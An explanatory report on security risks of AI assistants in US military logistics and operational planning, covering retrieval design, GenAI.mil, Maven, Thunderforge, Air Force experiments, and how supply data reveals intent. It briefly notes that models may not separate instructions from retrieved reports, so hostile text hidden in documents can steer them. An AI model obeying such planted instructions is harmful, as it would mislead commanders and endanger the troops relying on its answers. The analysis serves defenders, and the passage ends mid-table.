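# Security risks of AI assistants used in military logistics and operational planning

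## What the assistants are and where they are in use

Armed forces now use AI assistants to track supplies, draft orders and compare plans. An AI assistant is a language model connected to stored documents and software tools, and it answers questions and drafts or carries out staff work. The language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing to produce text in response to text. Logistics staff ask the assistants about fuel, ammunition and spare parts. Other staff use them for operational planning, which covers campaigns and major operations rather than single engagements. Much of that work is drawing up courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out the mission, for a commander to choose from.

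To be useful, an assistant needs access to stock levels, movement schedules and draft plans, and staff rely on its answers when they move ammunition and people. An enemy would therefore like to read the data and falsify the answers. Most of the public evidence is American, because the Pentagon has adopted these systems quickly and talks about them often.

### How an assistant answers a question

The example here is an invented assistant that helps a US Army division keep its artillery supplied with shells. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed building something similar on top of software the Army already has. All the details and numbers below are made up.

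A logistics officer asks whether any battalion will run out of 155 mm shells before the next convoy in four days. Before the question reaches the model, the surrounding software adds standing instructions from the developers, such as to give the source of every figure, and looks up who the officer is to determine which documents it may search.

The next step is retrieval, in which the software fetches stored documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model's training ended months ago, so it needs retrieval to get the figures in this morning's stock reports. In the usual design, the software splits each document into passages when it arrives and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to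 the question's. Here the search returns the convoy schedule, a page of supply rules and the battalions' latest LOGSTATs, which are US Army units' regular reports of their stocks, consumption and expected needs.

The software combines the instructions, the passages and the question into one long text and sends it to the model, which writes its reply a fragment of a word at a time. Labels can mark which parts are instructions and which are reports, but they don't guarantee that the model will treat the two differently. Many attacks on assistants exploit this weakness.

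One logistics status report (LOGSTAT) shows that a battalion has 640 shells and is firing 210 a day. The model needs a tool to find out what the depot could send, so it writes a short request in a fixed format, naming the ammunition database and the query. Ordinary software outside the model checks the request, runs it and pastes the result (900 shells at the depot) back into the text. Because the model has no direct access to the database, any hard limit on what it can look up or change has to be built into that software.

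The assistant replies that 640 shells will last about three days and that the battalion will be 200 short by the time the convoy arrives (4 × 210 − 640). It cites the LOGSTAT and drafts a request for 410 shells, enough to cover the shortfall and one more day's firing. The officer checks the figures and sends the request. If the platform keeps a history, it also stores this exchange, which is itself sensitive.

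### Chat assistants, decision support systems and agents

The assistants vary widely in how much they do without a person. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes between chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act on their own.

A chat assistant responds only when a user asks it something. For example, an officer might upload a logistics status report (LOGSTAT) and ask for a summary, which stays in the chat unless the officer uses it elsewhere.

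A decision support system gathers data continuously and proposes options while a person decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions that define the AI-enabled sort:

- taking in data of all kinds and organising it into a knowledge base
- generating information suited to each user's job
- letting users build their own displays and reports
- automating some of the steps that carry out a decision
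- sharing the knowledge base with other authorised users
- exchanging data directly with existing military systems

A decision support system doesn't have to include a language model, though newer ones increasingly do. Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, uses language models to draft plans and test courses of action. In the ammunition example, the system would monitor every battalion's stocks all day and warn of the shortage before anyone asked.

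An agent takes several steps on its own, such as querying a database and then filing a request. The resupply assistant would become an agent if it sent the request for 410 shells itself.

The boundaries between these types of assistant are loose. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision support system, automatically passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human approves, much as an agent would. For security, a system's label matters less than how far a wrong output can spread before a person checks it. A chat assistant's mistake misleads one officer, while a shared knowledge base can show the same mistake on every screen in the headquarters, and an agent can act on it by sending out a truck.

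### What security protects, and how the Pentagon grades it

Security specialists divide their task into keeping secrets secret (confidentiality), keeping data correct (integrity) and keeping the system usable (availability). All three apply to the battalion's 640 shells. If an enemy reads the figure, confidentiality has failed, and the enemy knows roughly when the guns will run out of ammunition. If someone changes it to 1,640, integrity has failed, and the assistant reports nearly eight days of supply without raising an alarm. A clerk's typing error would do the same damage with no enemy involved. If the server is down on the morning the officer needs the figure, availability has failed, even if the data is accurate and well guarded.

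American rules are mostly about the first of the three. The US government classifies its secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Controlled unclassified information is not secret, but rules require agencies to protect it. The Pentagon also assigns each cloud system an Impact Level based on the information it may hold. Level 5 systems may hold controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 systems may hold information up to Secret.

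The meaning of level 7 is less clear. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) says it covers Top Secret material. The German broadcaster DW says levels 6 and 7 both stop at Secret. The two specialist outlets are more likely to be right, since level 7 would have little purpose if it had the same ceiling as level 6.

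An Impact Level describes the environment that hosts a model. It does not measure whether the model gives correct answers or ignores hostile instructions hidden in documents.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), offered the service to military personnel, civilians and contractors. It described all the platform's tools as Impact Level 5 and "secure for operational use", but an Impact Level 5 rating is not enough to support the second claim.

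OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both had cleared level 5. The Pentagon expects people to use its version of ChatGPT for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use.

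GenAI.mil has most of the invented assistant's features. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists file uploads, retrieval from users' own documents, web search and lasting chat histories, and reports more than 57 million prompts by May. The CDAO is also connecting GenAI.mil to the contents of GAMECHANGER, an older search tool with more than 50,000 defence policy documents. Each of these features gives the model more information to use, but also lets in unchecked text or gathers sensitive text in one place.

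Officials have given conflicting user counts. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, spoke of more than 1.2 million separate users. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million did so nearly every day (Harper, 2026). Unless daily use fell by two thirds over the summer, Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever tried it. Within two days of Mazol's remarks, the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026), which exceeds Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform.

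The baseline is also uncertain. Michael gave a figure of 80,000 AI users for December 2025, while Mazol gave the same figure for the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier. But an earlier unclassified chatbot, NIPRGPT, had about 700,000 users before it closed at the end of 2025, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from a special operations association. (The Army had already blocked NIPRGPT over cybersecurity and data governance.) If that user figure is right, part of GenAI.mil's growth comes from people switching tools. Mazol's figure of half a million is the most useful for judging exposure, since it counts the people who regularly put their work through the system.

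Users also build agents on the platform. Glassman said in April that they had made 100,000 in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. A Pentagon press release of 1 May put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Neither figure came with a definition of an agent, and many may be little more than saved instructions for a repeated chore. It would be important to know how many can change a record or send a message. In September the chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was still looking at how to integrate agents and map the work they do.

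The Pentagon wants the same kind of tool on its classified networks. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX) to deploy their AI at levels 6 and 7, and added Oracle later that day. Breaking Defense noted that it gave no date for the models' arrival. In Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Andrew Mapes, then acting deputy to the chief digital and AI officer, said that GenAI.mil itself should extend to both levels. In late September, Mazol still described the move to the Secret network, the Top Secret network and the even more restricted special access programmes as yet to come.

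Language models were used for classified work well before this, through other routes. CamoGPT, one of the older military chatbots, can process Secret information, according to SOAA. Anthropic's Claude was used on classified networks through Maven. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

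### The Maven Smart System

Maven has fewer users than GenAI.mil but is used much closer to operations. The software company Palantir supplies the system, which combines drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics data and supply chain status into one picture for commanders. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, 20 people there were using it for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison is about choosing targets, and nobody has published a similar one for supply.

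Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. A 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). An official put active users at 20,000 in 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences. Mazol said there were about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, and attributed the increase to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary had ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a permanent, formally funded programme, by the end of the fiscal year.

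Since 1 October 2026, the Marine Corps has offered Maven Smart System accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the covered commands, on the networks they are already allowed to use. An unnamed source told Vincent that this includes unclassified, Secret and Top Secret versions (*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

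How much logistics work Maven does is less clear. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley said in early September that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Later that month, he told a conference that the department was "not good at" integrating its supply chain and logistics workflows, a challenge he said it was now attacking. These statements could both be true if Maven's logistics functions cover only part of the supply chain. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. This consolidation leaves fewer systems to defend but increases the loss if an intruder gets into Maven.

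### Other armed forces

There is less public evidence from elsewhere, and most of it concerns intelligence and targeting. Ukraine has adopted Delta, which gives its forces a shared picture of the battlefield, and Israel has adopted Gospel and Lavender, which help to select targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group these with China's experiments in strategic and tactical decision support, but warn that the systems differ substantially. According to Drinkall, China has also made AI in military planning a national priority, and the United Kingdom has tried language models in training simulations and in tools that combine intelligence from many sources. In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. This headquarters, which serves 32 countries, therefore also takes on any weaknesses in the American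 design.

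## The logistics and planning tasks they support

Much of the work AI assistants do in a headquarters is clerical, such as collecting figures from many units, comparing them and turning them into an order, a schedule or a briefing. How much harm a wrong answer could do depends partly on whether the assistant reads (answers questions or summarises documents), drafts (writes an order or plan for a person to approve) or acts (sends the order or changes a record itself).

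| Task | Data it needs | What it produces | Role | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition resupply | Unit and depot stocks, fire plans, trucks, routes | Ammunition orders, delivery plans | Drafts | Proposed, though some parts exist |
| Air tasking | Targets, weapons, aircraft, crews, fuel | Target lists, schedules, flying orders | Drafts | Proposed |
| Transport | Aircraft movements, cargo, diplomatic cables | Summaries of movements and delays | Reads | In use |
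| Maintenance and spare parts | Equipment status, parts stocks, repair records | Forecasts, requests for parts | Reads and drafts | Early |
| Theatre-level planning | Intelligence, available forces, guidance, existing plans | Draft plans, comparisons of courses of action | Drafts | Prototype at two commands |
| Routine staff writing | Reports, messages, policy documents | Summaries, reports, slides | Reads and drafts | In wide use |

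In public accounts, no assistant acts on its own in any of the tasks in the table. Maven's fire orders come closest, but a person approves them first.

The first two rows come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who go through both processes step by step. They propose these systems and write that their solutions "do not exist", though some of the parts may be in development.

### Supplying artillery with ammunition

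Maven helps the Army choose targets faster, so the guns fire more and run out of shells sooner. Resupply still depends on emails, calls and chat messages between units and planners. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide resupply into four steps and suggest how an extended version of Maven could help with each.

1. Staff forecast how much ammunition the units will need, based on the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy's situation. Maven already holds the targets, so it could generate this forecast.
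2. Staff find out what each unit has and what it has fired. Units report this in their LOGSTATs, which look 24 to 72 hours ahead but have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An Army software team is working on a digital replacement, LOG TAK, which could feed its figures straight into Maven.
3. Staff write the order. They check the units' figures, ask what is available along the supply chain and fill in the request by hand. Maven could instead keep a draft order constantly up to date, ready for a commander to review and send.
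4. Staff plan the delivery and carry it out. They need trucks, crews and passable roads, and they have to coordinate with the supply point, the receiving unit and the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross. With a live map of routes and threats, software could produce a delivery plan in minutes.

Language models would do only a small part of this work. Planning deliveries is a scheduling problem, which companies such as UPS solve every day with specialised algorithms, though not off-road or under fire. The two researchers don't want a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" (one likely to make up false statements) to run everything. They give language models narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document for allies. Anyone securing such a system therefore has to examine the forecasting and scheduling software too, since a false report of a closed road could distort the schedule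 without reaching the language model.

The nearest real counterpart is Gallatin AI's Navigator. According to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*, it already runs inside Maven and takes data from the Army's official record systems to show planners their stocks, personnel and equipment in one view. That covers roughly the second step and some of the third.

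### Planning a day of air operations

The joint air tasking cycle turns a commander's guidance into orders for one day's flying. It takes 72 hours, so three or four days may pass before aircraft strike a new target. Urgent targets can go through a faster process, but only a few aircraft stand by for it.

The first 12 hours are for strategic guidance, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not cover. From 60 to 36 hours before the flying day, planners research targets and rank them in a single list. They mostly use spreadsheets and slides, and classification rules and poor network connections often force them to work on separate copies. If new information moves a target to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send aircraft to bomb it. A shared system would eliminate the old copies.

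Between 48 and 18 hours before flying, planners do two jobs, one much better suited to AI than the other. They first choose weapons and aircraft for each target. Two researchers who studied this process think AI tools are unlikely to do this reliably, and would use them only to gather information about the available weapons, crews and fuel. Planners then fit all the missions into one schedule, which is much like assigning parcels to vans. The researchers expect software to cut this step from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. The current duration is inferred from a 2005 dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, so the saving is a rough estimate.

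Between 18 and 12 hours before flying, staff turn the schedule into orders that give every aircraft its call sign, radio frequencies and refuelling times. Most of these orders follow a rigid format that conventional software can fill in. A language model would be more useful for the special instructions, which are mostly for people to read. The system could also apply each foreign partner's release rules to remove whatever that partner is not allowed to see. A mistake there would disclose secrets to the partner's forces.

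The crews then fly the missions over 24 hours, while other staff assess the results. Existing tools already support both of these stages.

Much of the expected benefit comes from handling late changes. The target list locks 36 hours before flying, and adding a target after that can mean moving aircraft, tankers and escorts throughout the plan. Software could work through these changes quickly and offer planners several options. The study counts 60 of the 72 hours as open to acceleration, but it counts overlapping stages separately. Together, those stages cover 48 hours, from 60 to 12 hours before flying.

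The study lists seven newer Air Force planning tools, only one of which appears to run on live data in working air operations centres.

### Transport, repairs and buying

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, has provided the best public account of AI in wartime logistics. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, it put data scientists and engineers in its operations centre, next to the people who run the movements. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, told Vincent (2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*) that the data scientists and engineers built about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all inside Maven.

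One tool went through hundreds of pages of State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as those about restrictions on bases and overflight. Each morning, another took about 15 seconds to summarise 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows for the commander, showing what had moved and how much of it was late. Samuelson said a team of four or five people used to spend hours preparing this summary.

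He gave no error rate for either tool. He had asked for a first working version of each app within 24 hours, which leaves little time to check whether a summary omits a delayed flight. Some of the prototypes are still in use. The command's head, General Randall Reed, told DefenseScoop (2026) in April, more generally, that information technology and "smart" systems had helped speed up the development of options and decisions.

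Evidence on maintenance and spare parts is thinner. An assistant for this work would compare the condition of vehicles and aircraft with the stock of parts, predict what will run out and draft requests. *Toward an AI-Powered Logistics Grid for Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul* (2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, argues for a much larger system of this kind. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for all the services, is at an early stage with forecasting. Swank (2026), in *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration*, described one of its branches as just starting to use AI for predictions in April.

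The Army has also tried AI in contracting, which is how a deployed force buys goods and services. Three contracting officers used Maven and an AI simulation to support an Army corps in a 17-day exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise*. A tool used for this work would have access to information about what the force lacks and which companies it plans to buy from.

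### Theatre-level planning with Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's main public attempt to use language models for operational planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, chose Scale AI to lead it in March 2025. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) named Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Two combatant commands, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, were to be the first users.

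The Pentagon wanted software that could summarise large volumes of planning information, draft operations plans and orders, and run automated wargames to show the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each course of action. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reported that the first deployments were meant to support campaign development, resource allocation across a theatre and strategic assessment. An assistant used for these tasks would need information on which forces are available, where they are short and what the commander intends.

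According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in May 2025 in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. By autumn 2026, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored web page for an e-book, was advertising "real-world results" from both commands and a 36% cut in planning time.

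The 36% figure seems to cover less than the advertisement suggests. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short summary of a Breaking Defense item about the same e-book, applies it to mission analysis, the early step in which staff work out what their task requires. It says an independent "leading defense research organization" compared teams using the tools with control groups and found output of equal or higher quality. Neither page names the organisation or gives the number of teams.

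Some of Thunderforge's more ambitious features may still be plans. Scale AI writes that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight to test courses of action. The public evidence supports calling Thunderforge a prototype that two commands have used and that had favourable results in one test of one planning step.

NATO announced in August 2026 that its version of Maven was fully operational after extensive testing across Allied Command Operations, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). The alliance's headquarters had used it in exercises to follow events and support decisions.

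### Routine staff writing

Military AI assistants are probably used mostly for summaries, emails, reports and slides, given that GenAI.mil has several times as many regular users as Maven. This task is the hardest to describe in advance because the data is whatever a user pastes in or uploads. That could be an email with nothing sensitive in it or a briefing that includes half of a movement plan.

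Some of this writing feeds directly into operations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect decision support systems to generate situation updates, mission reports and fragmentary orders (short changes to an existing order). They also report that several headquarters under three- and four-star commanders already brief straight from Maven's screens instead of making slides. This saves copying but removes a step in which a staff officer would have looked at each number.

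### How well the tools perform

The best-known performance claim, that 20 people with Maven did the targeting work of 2,000, comes from Probasco's earlier study, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use the comparison to argue that similar gains are possible in ammunition supply and air tasking, but they haven't measured gains in either. The comparison also spans 2003 to 2022, when sensors, networks and ordinary software improved, so Maven can't account for the whole gain.

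*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. Like the previous figure, this one measures how much work was done, not how often the system was wrong.

Officials are more cautious about other uses. At a conference in November 2026, Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, praised AI for recognising targets but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". On the same panel, Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, called AI a "critical force enabler" for personnel and logistics management (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). He gave no figures for logistics.

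The US Air Force has published more measurements than anyone else, from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH. The experiments test battle management, which means directing aircraft and weapons during a fight, so the courses of action they involve are smaller in scale than those a theatre commander chooses between.

The Air Force claimed that the first DASH experiment, in 2025, showed a seven-fold increase in speed with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, that summer, six company teams and one military team watched crews work, built tools in two weeks and then had crews with the tools compete against crews without them. The crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)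 calculates this as 400 times as many per minute.

Some of those plans would have failed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Such a plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the weapon or hasn't checked the weather.

Claude did not say what share of the plans were unworkable. According to an official account from Air University, the tools were about as accurate as people, but one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time. A single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the same account. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a crew could check. If only 70% were valid, 1,800 of the 6,000 would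 be wrong.

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most favourable result. Tools from six companies and staff from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on the same problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. The staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were viable. According to an official account from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the best tool reached 97%, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

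The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the comparison favoured the AI tools in several ways. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training and put them under time pressure. The staff had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, while the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The data was simulated and unclassified. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and none of the six tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force didn't publish the other five tools' scores.

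The next experiment, in May 2026, combined several tools. One identified possible actions against a target, another ranked the aircraft or other means of carrying them out, and a third added the support they would need. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the data analysis was still under way, and neither article reports what share of the plans were unworkable.

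A tool's error rate matters more when other tools depend on its output. If three tools in a chain were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent and uncorrected, the whole chain would be right only 73% of the time.

In a further DASH experiment in July 2026, teams again had to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's official account, Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Software measured every trial as it ran, but the account includes no results for speed or viability. So the Air Force has good evidence that these tools are fast, but much less evidence that they are reliable. The published accounts also describe no attempt to feed the tools false data, as an enemy would try to do.

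### Why the data has to be in one place

Planning software can assign only the trucks, crews and shells recorded in its data. To plan ammunition supply, it needs data on expected demand, stocks held by units, in depots and in transit, and the available transport and routes. The US armed forces have all of this information, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found it scattered among individual units, in spreadsheets, slides, notebooks and people's heads. At practically every command they contacted, someone joked about the reliance on Microsoft Office.

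In one example from air planning, a target requires four missiles of a type that only qualified pilots may fire. The system finds two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two free pilots. But if the squadron's training records aren't in the system, someone still has to ask the squadron whether those pilots are qualified, so the software saves very little time even if it finds the aircraft quickly.

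Getting the records is mainly a bureaucratic problem. Units worry that others will misread their data or find mistakes in it, and the Pentagon has been trying to overcome this reluctance for 20 years. It has made good progress in sharing data on intelligence and the locations of its own forces, but little in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks, drivers and spare parts. That may be why AI has helped with targeting sooner than with supply, and is a reason to doubt that the 20-for-2,000 result will carry over easily to supply.

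The pressure to pool data is now strong. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered all parts of the department to catalogue their data and how to access it, at every classification level. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, told a conference in June that winning a fight over supply lines would depend on "having access to data" (DefenseScoop, 2026). An enemy who broke into the pooled data would gain the same advantage.

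### The ammunition assistant in more detail

The invented ammunition assistant depends on pooled data too. It reads LOGSTATs from the battalions, fire plans that show how much each battalion expects to shoot, and route reports on roads and bridges. It can also look up depot stocks in the ammunition database and run conventional route-planning software. It writes draft orders, but only the logistics officer can send them. All figures below are invented.

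Using only the LOGSTAT, the assistant calculated that a battalion with 640 shells, firing 210 a day, would be 200 short when the convoy arrived in four days. But under the fire plan, the battalion expects to fire 210 shells on each of the first two days and 300 on each of the next two, a total of 1,020. It will therefore be 380 short and will run out during the third day.

The convoy would come too late, so the assistant drafts an order for a separate delivery by the end of the second day. The order is for 680 of the depot's 900 shells, enough to cover the shortage and one more day at the higher rate. According to a route report, a bridge on the main road can no longer carry heavy trucks, so the route planner picks a longer road and assigns four trucks, each carrying 170 shells.

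The officer checks the draft order against the three source documents and sends it. Battalion clerks wrote the logistics status report (LOGSTAT), artillery planners wrote the fire plan, and engineers wrote the route report. A mistake by any of them, or an intruder in any of their accounts, could have changed the order. The one-page order shows how many shells the battalion has, when it plans to fire more, and which road the trucks will take.

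## What a leak would reveal

An enemy who read the invented one-page order within two days could attack the four trucks on the longer road. The battalion would then run out of shells on the third day, just as its rate of fire was due to rise. A week later the page would be much less useful, though it would still show how fast the battalion uses ammunition.

The harm from a leak depends on what an enemy could do with the information, how long it would stay useful, and whether the enemy could have learned it anyway. A satellite can photograph a depot's trucks, for example, but not the stock figures in its database. The harm also depends on whether the owner finds out, because a division that knows its order has leaked can reroute its trucks.

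The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels for US government information, based on the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Doing the same for unclassified data is useful because a commander can weigh a specific harm, such as the enemy learning that a battalion can't keep firing past the third day, but not a general label like "sensitive logistics data".

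### Supply data as a sign of intent

Troops near a border may be there to attack, to train or to frighten a neighbour. Their supplies help show which, because an attack needs ammunition, fuel and medical care in place beforehand, and a bluff doesn't need most of these.

In late January 2022, Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and governments disagreed about whether it would invade. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) cited three US officials who said the build-up now included blood and other supplies for treating casualties. Current and former officials told Reuters that such concrete indicators were critical in judging whether Russia was ready to invade. Stored red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, so sending them to the border just for show would be wasteful. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022),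 from a research group at the Atlantic Council, also noted movements of blood and food on 1 February.

Ukraine's defence ministry said the claim was unconfirmed and might be part of Russia's psychological warfare, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops*. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The invasion doesn't prove that moving blood forward is a reliable sign of an attack, because an analyst would also need to know how often armies do this and then don't attack. The ministry's suspicion was reasonable in principle, since a government that knows others are watching its supplies can move some of them to mislead.

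### How three weak signs add up

An observer can combine several weak signs into a fairly confident guess. In an invented example, an enemy analyst gives a division a 10% chance of launching an offensive this month. The analyst would raise that estimate after learning that the division is stockpiling more shells than it fires, that engineers have checked the bridges leading to the front, and that fuel has moved forward.

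The value of each sign depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is if an offensive is coming than if it isn't. The analyst believes armies stockpile shells before 60% of offensives and in 20% of other months, a ratio of 3. The analyst's figures for the bridge checks are 50% and 25%, a ratio of 2, and for the fuel they are 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and each new sign multiplies the left-hand number by its ratio. The probability is the left-hand number divided by the sum of the two. The final odds here are 24 to 9, so the probability is 24 divided by 33, or about 73%.

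| What the analyst knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an offensive | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Extra shells | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Bridge checks as well | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Fuel moved forward as well | 4 | 24 to 9 | about 73% |

No single sign would have raised the probability above 31%. The result also depends on the starting estimate, and an analyst who began at 1% would reach only about 20%.

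Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent both among months with an offensive and among months without one. Within each group, seeing one sign must not make the others more or less likely. Real supply data often breaks this rule. For example, a large training exercise could bring shells, bridge checks and fuel together with no attack planned.

In the extreme case, fuel never moves forward unless the other two signs are already present. The analyst then learns no more from seeing all three signs than from seeing the fuel move. The combined ratio is 4, and the probability is about 31%. An analyst who multiplied the ratios anyway would get 24 and about 73%, which is far too confident.

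Dependence between the signs can also make them stronger evidence. If all three coincided in quiet months half as often as they would if they were independent, the combined ratio would be 48 and the probability about 84%.

Someone with a copy of the assistant's data has an advantage over an outside observer because the data also shows what is not happening. If the records showed the shells and bridge checks but no fuel moving, the probability of an offensive would fall from 40% to about 31%. A satellite analyst who sees no fuel trucks may have missed them. An intruder who finds a draft plan for the offensive has little need for this calculation, except to judge whether the commander will carry out the plan.

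### When harmless facts become sensitive together

Combining harmless facts into a sensitive picture is called aggregation. Bridge inspections and fuel deliveries are routine, but a list that shows both alongside a growing stock of shells may reveal a planned offensive.

Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's executive order, US officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Concern about compilations predates AI assistants. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy had told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because of the large volume of data on its networks. An earlier executive order, with the same wording on compilations, was then in force.

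The rule is hard to apply to an assistant, which can produce a sensitive new combination of information in seconds for any user who asks the right question. Someone has to notice that the combination is sensitive, and only designated officials may make an original decision to classify it. An employee without that power who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

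A system cleared only for controlled unclassified information could combine unclassified facts into an answer that belongs on the Secret network, even if no user uploaded anything secret. People who summarise classified documents must carry the markings over to the summary, and software can help, but unclassified sources have no classification marking to carry over. Pentagon officials have raised a similar concern about models that combine unclassified facts from their training data, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026).

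The case for classifying a compilation of unclassified information is weaker when the pieces are public, because an enemy can collect them and put them together without help. Even then, a stolen compilation would save the enemy the work of finding the relevant facts and checking them. The case is stronger for a division's stock reports, which are on internal networks even when they are unclassified.

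### What the assistant holds

The table shows what an enemy could learn from each type of data in the hypothetical ammunition assistant. The judgements in the last column are rough and would vary with the pace of the fighting.

| Data | What an enemy could learn | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
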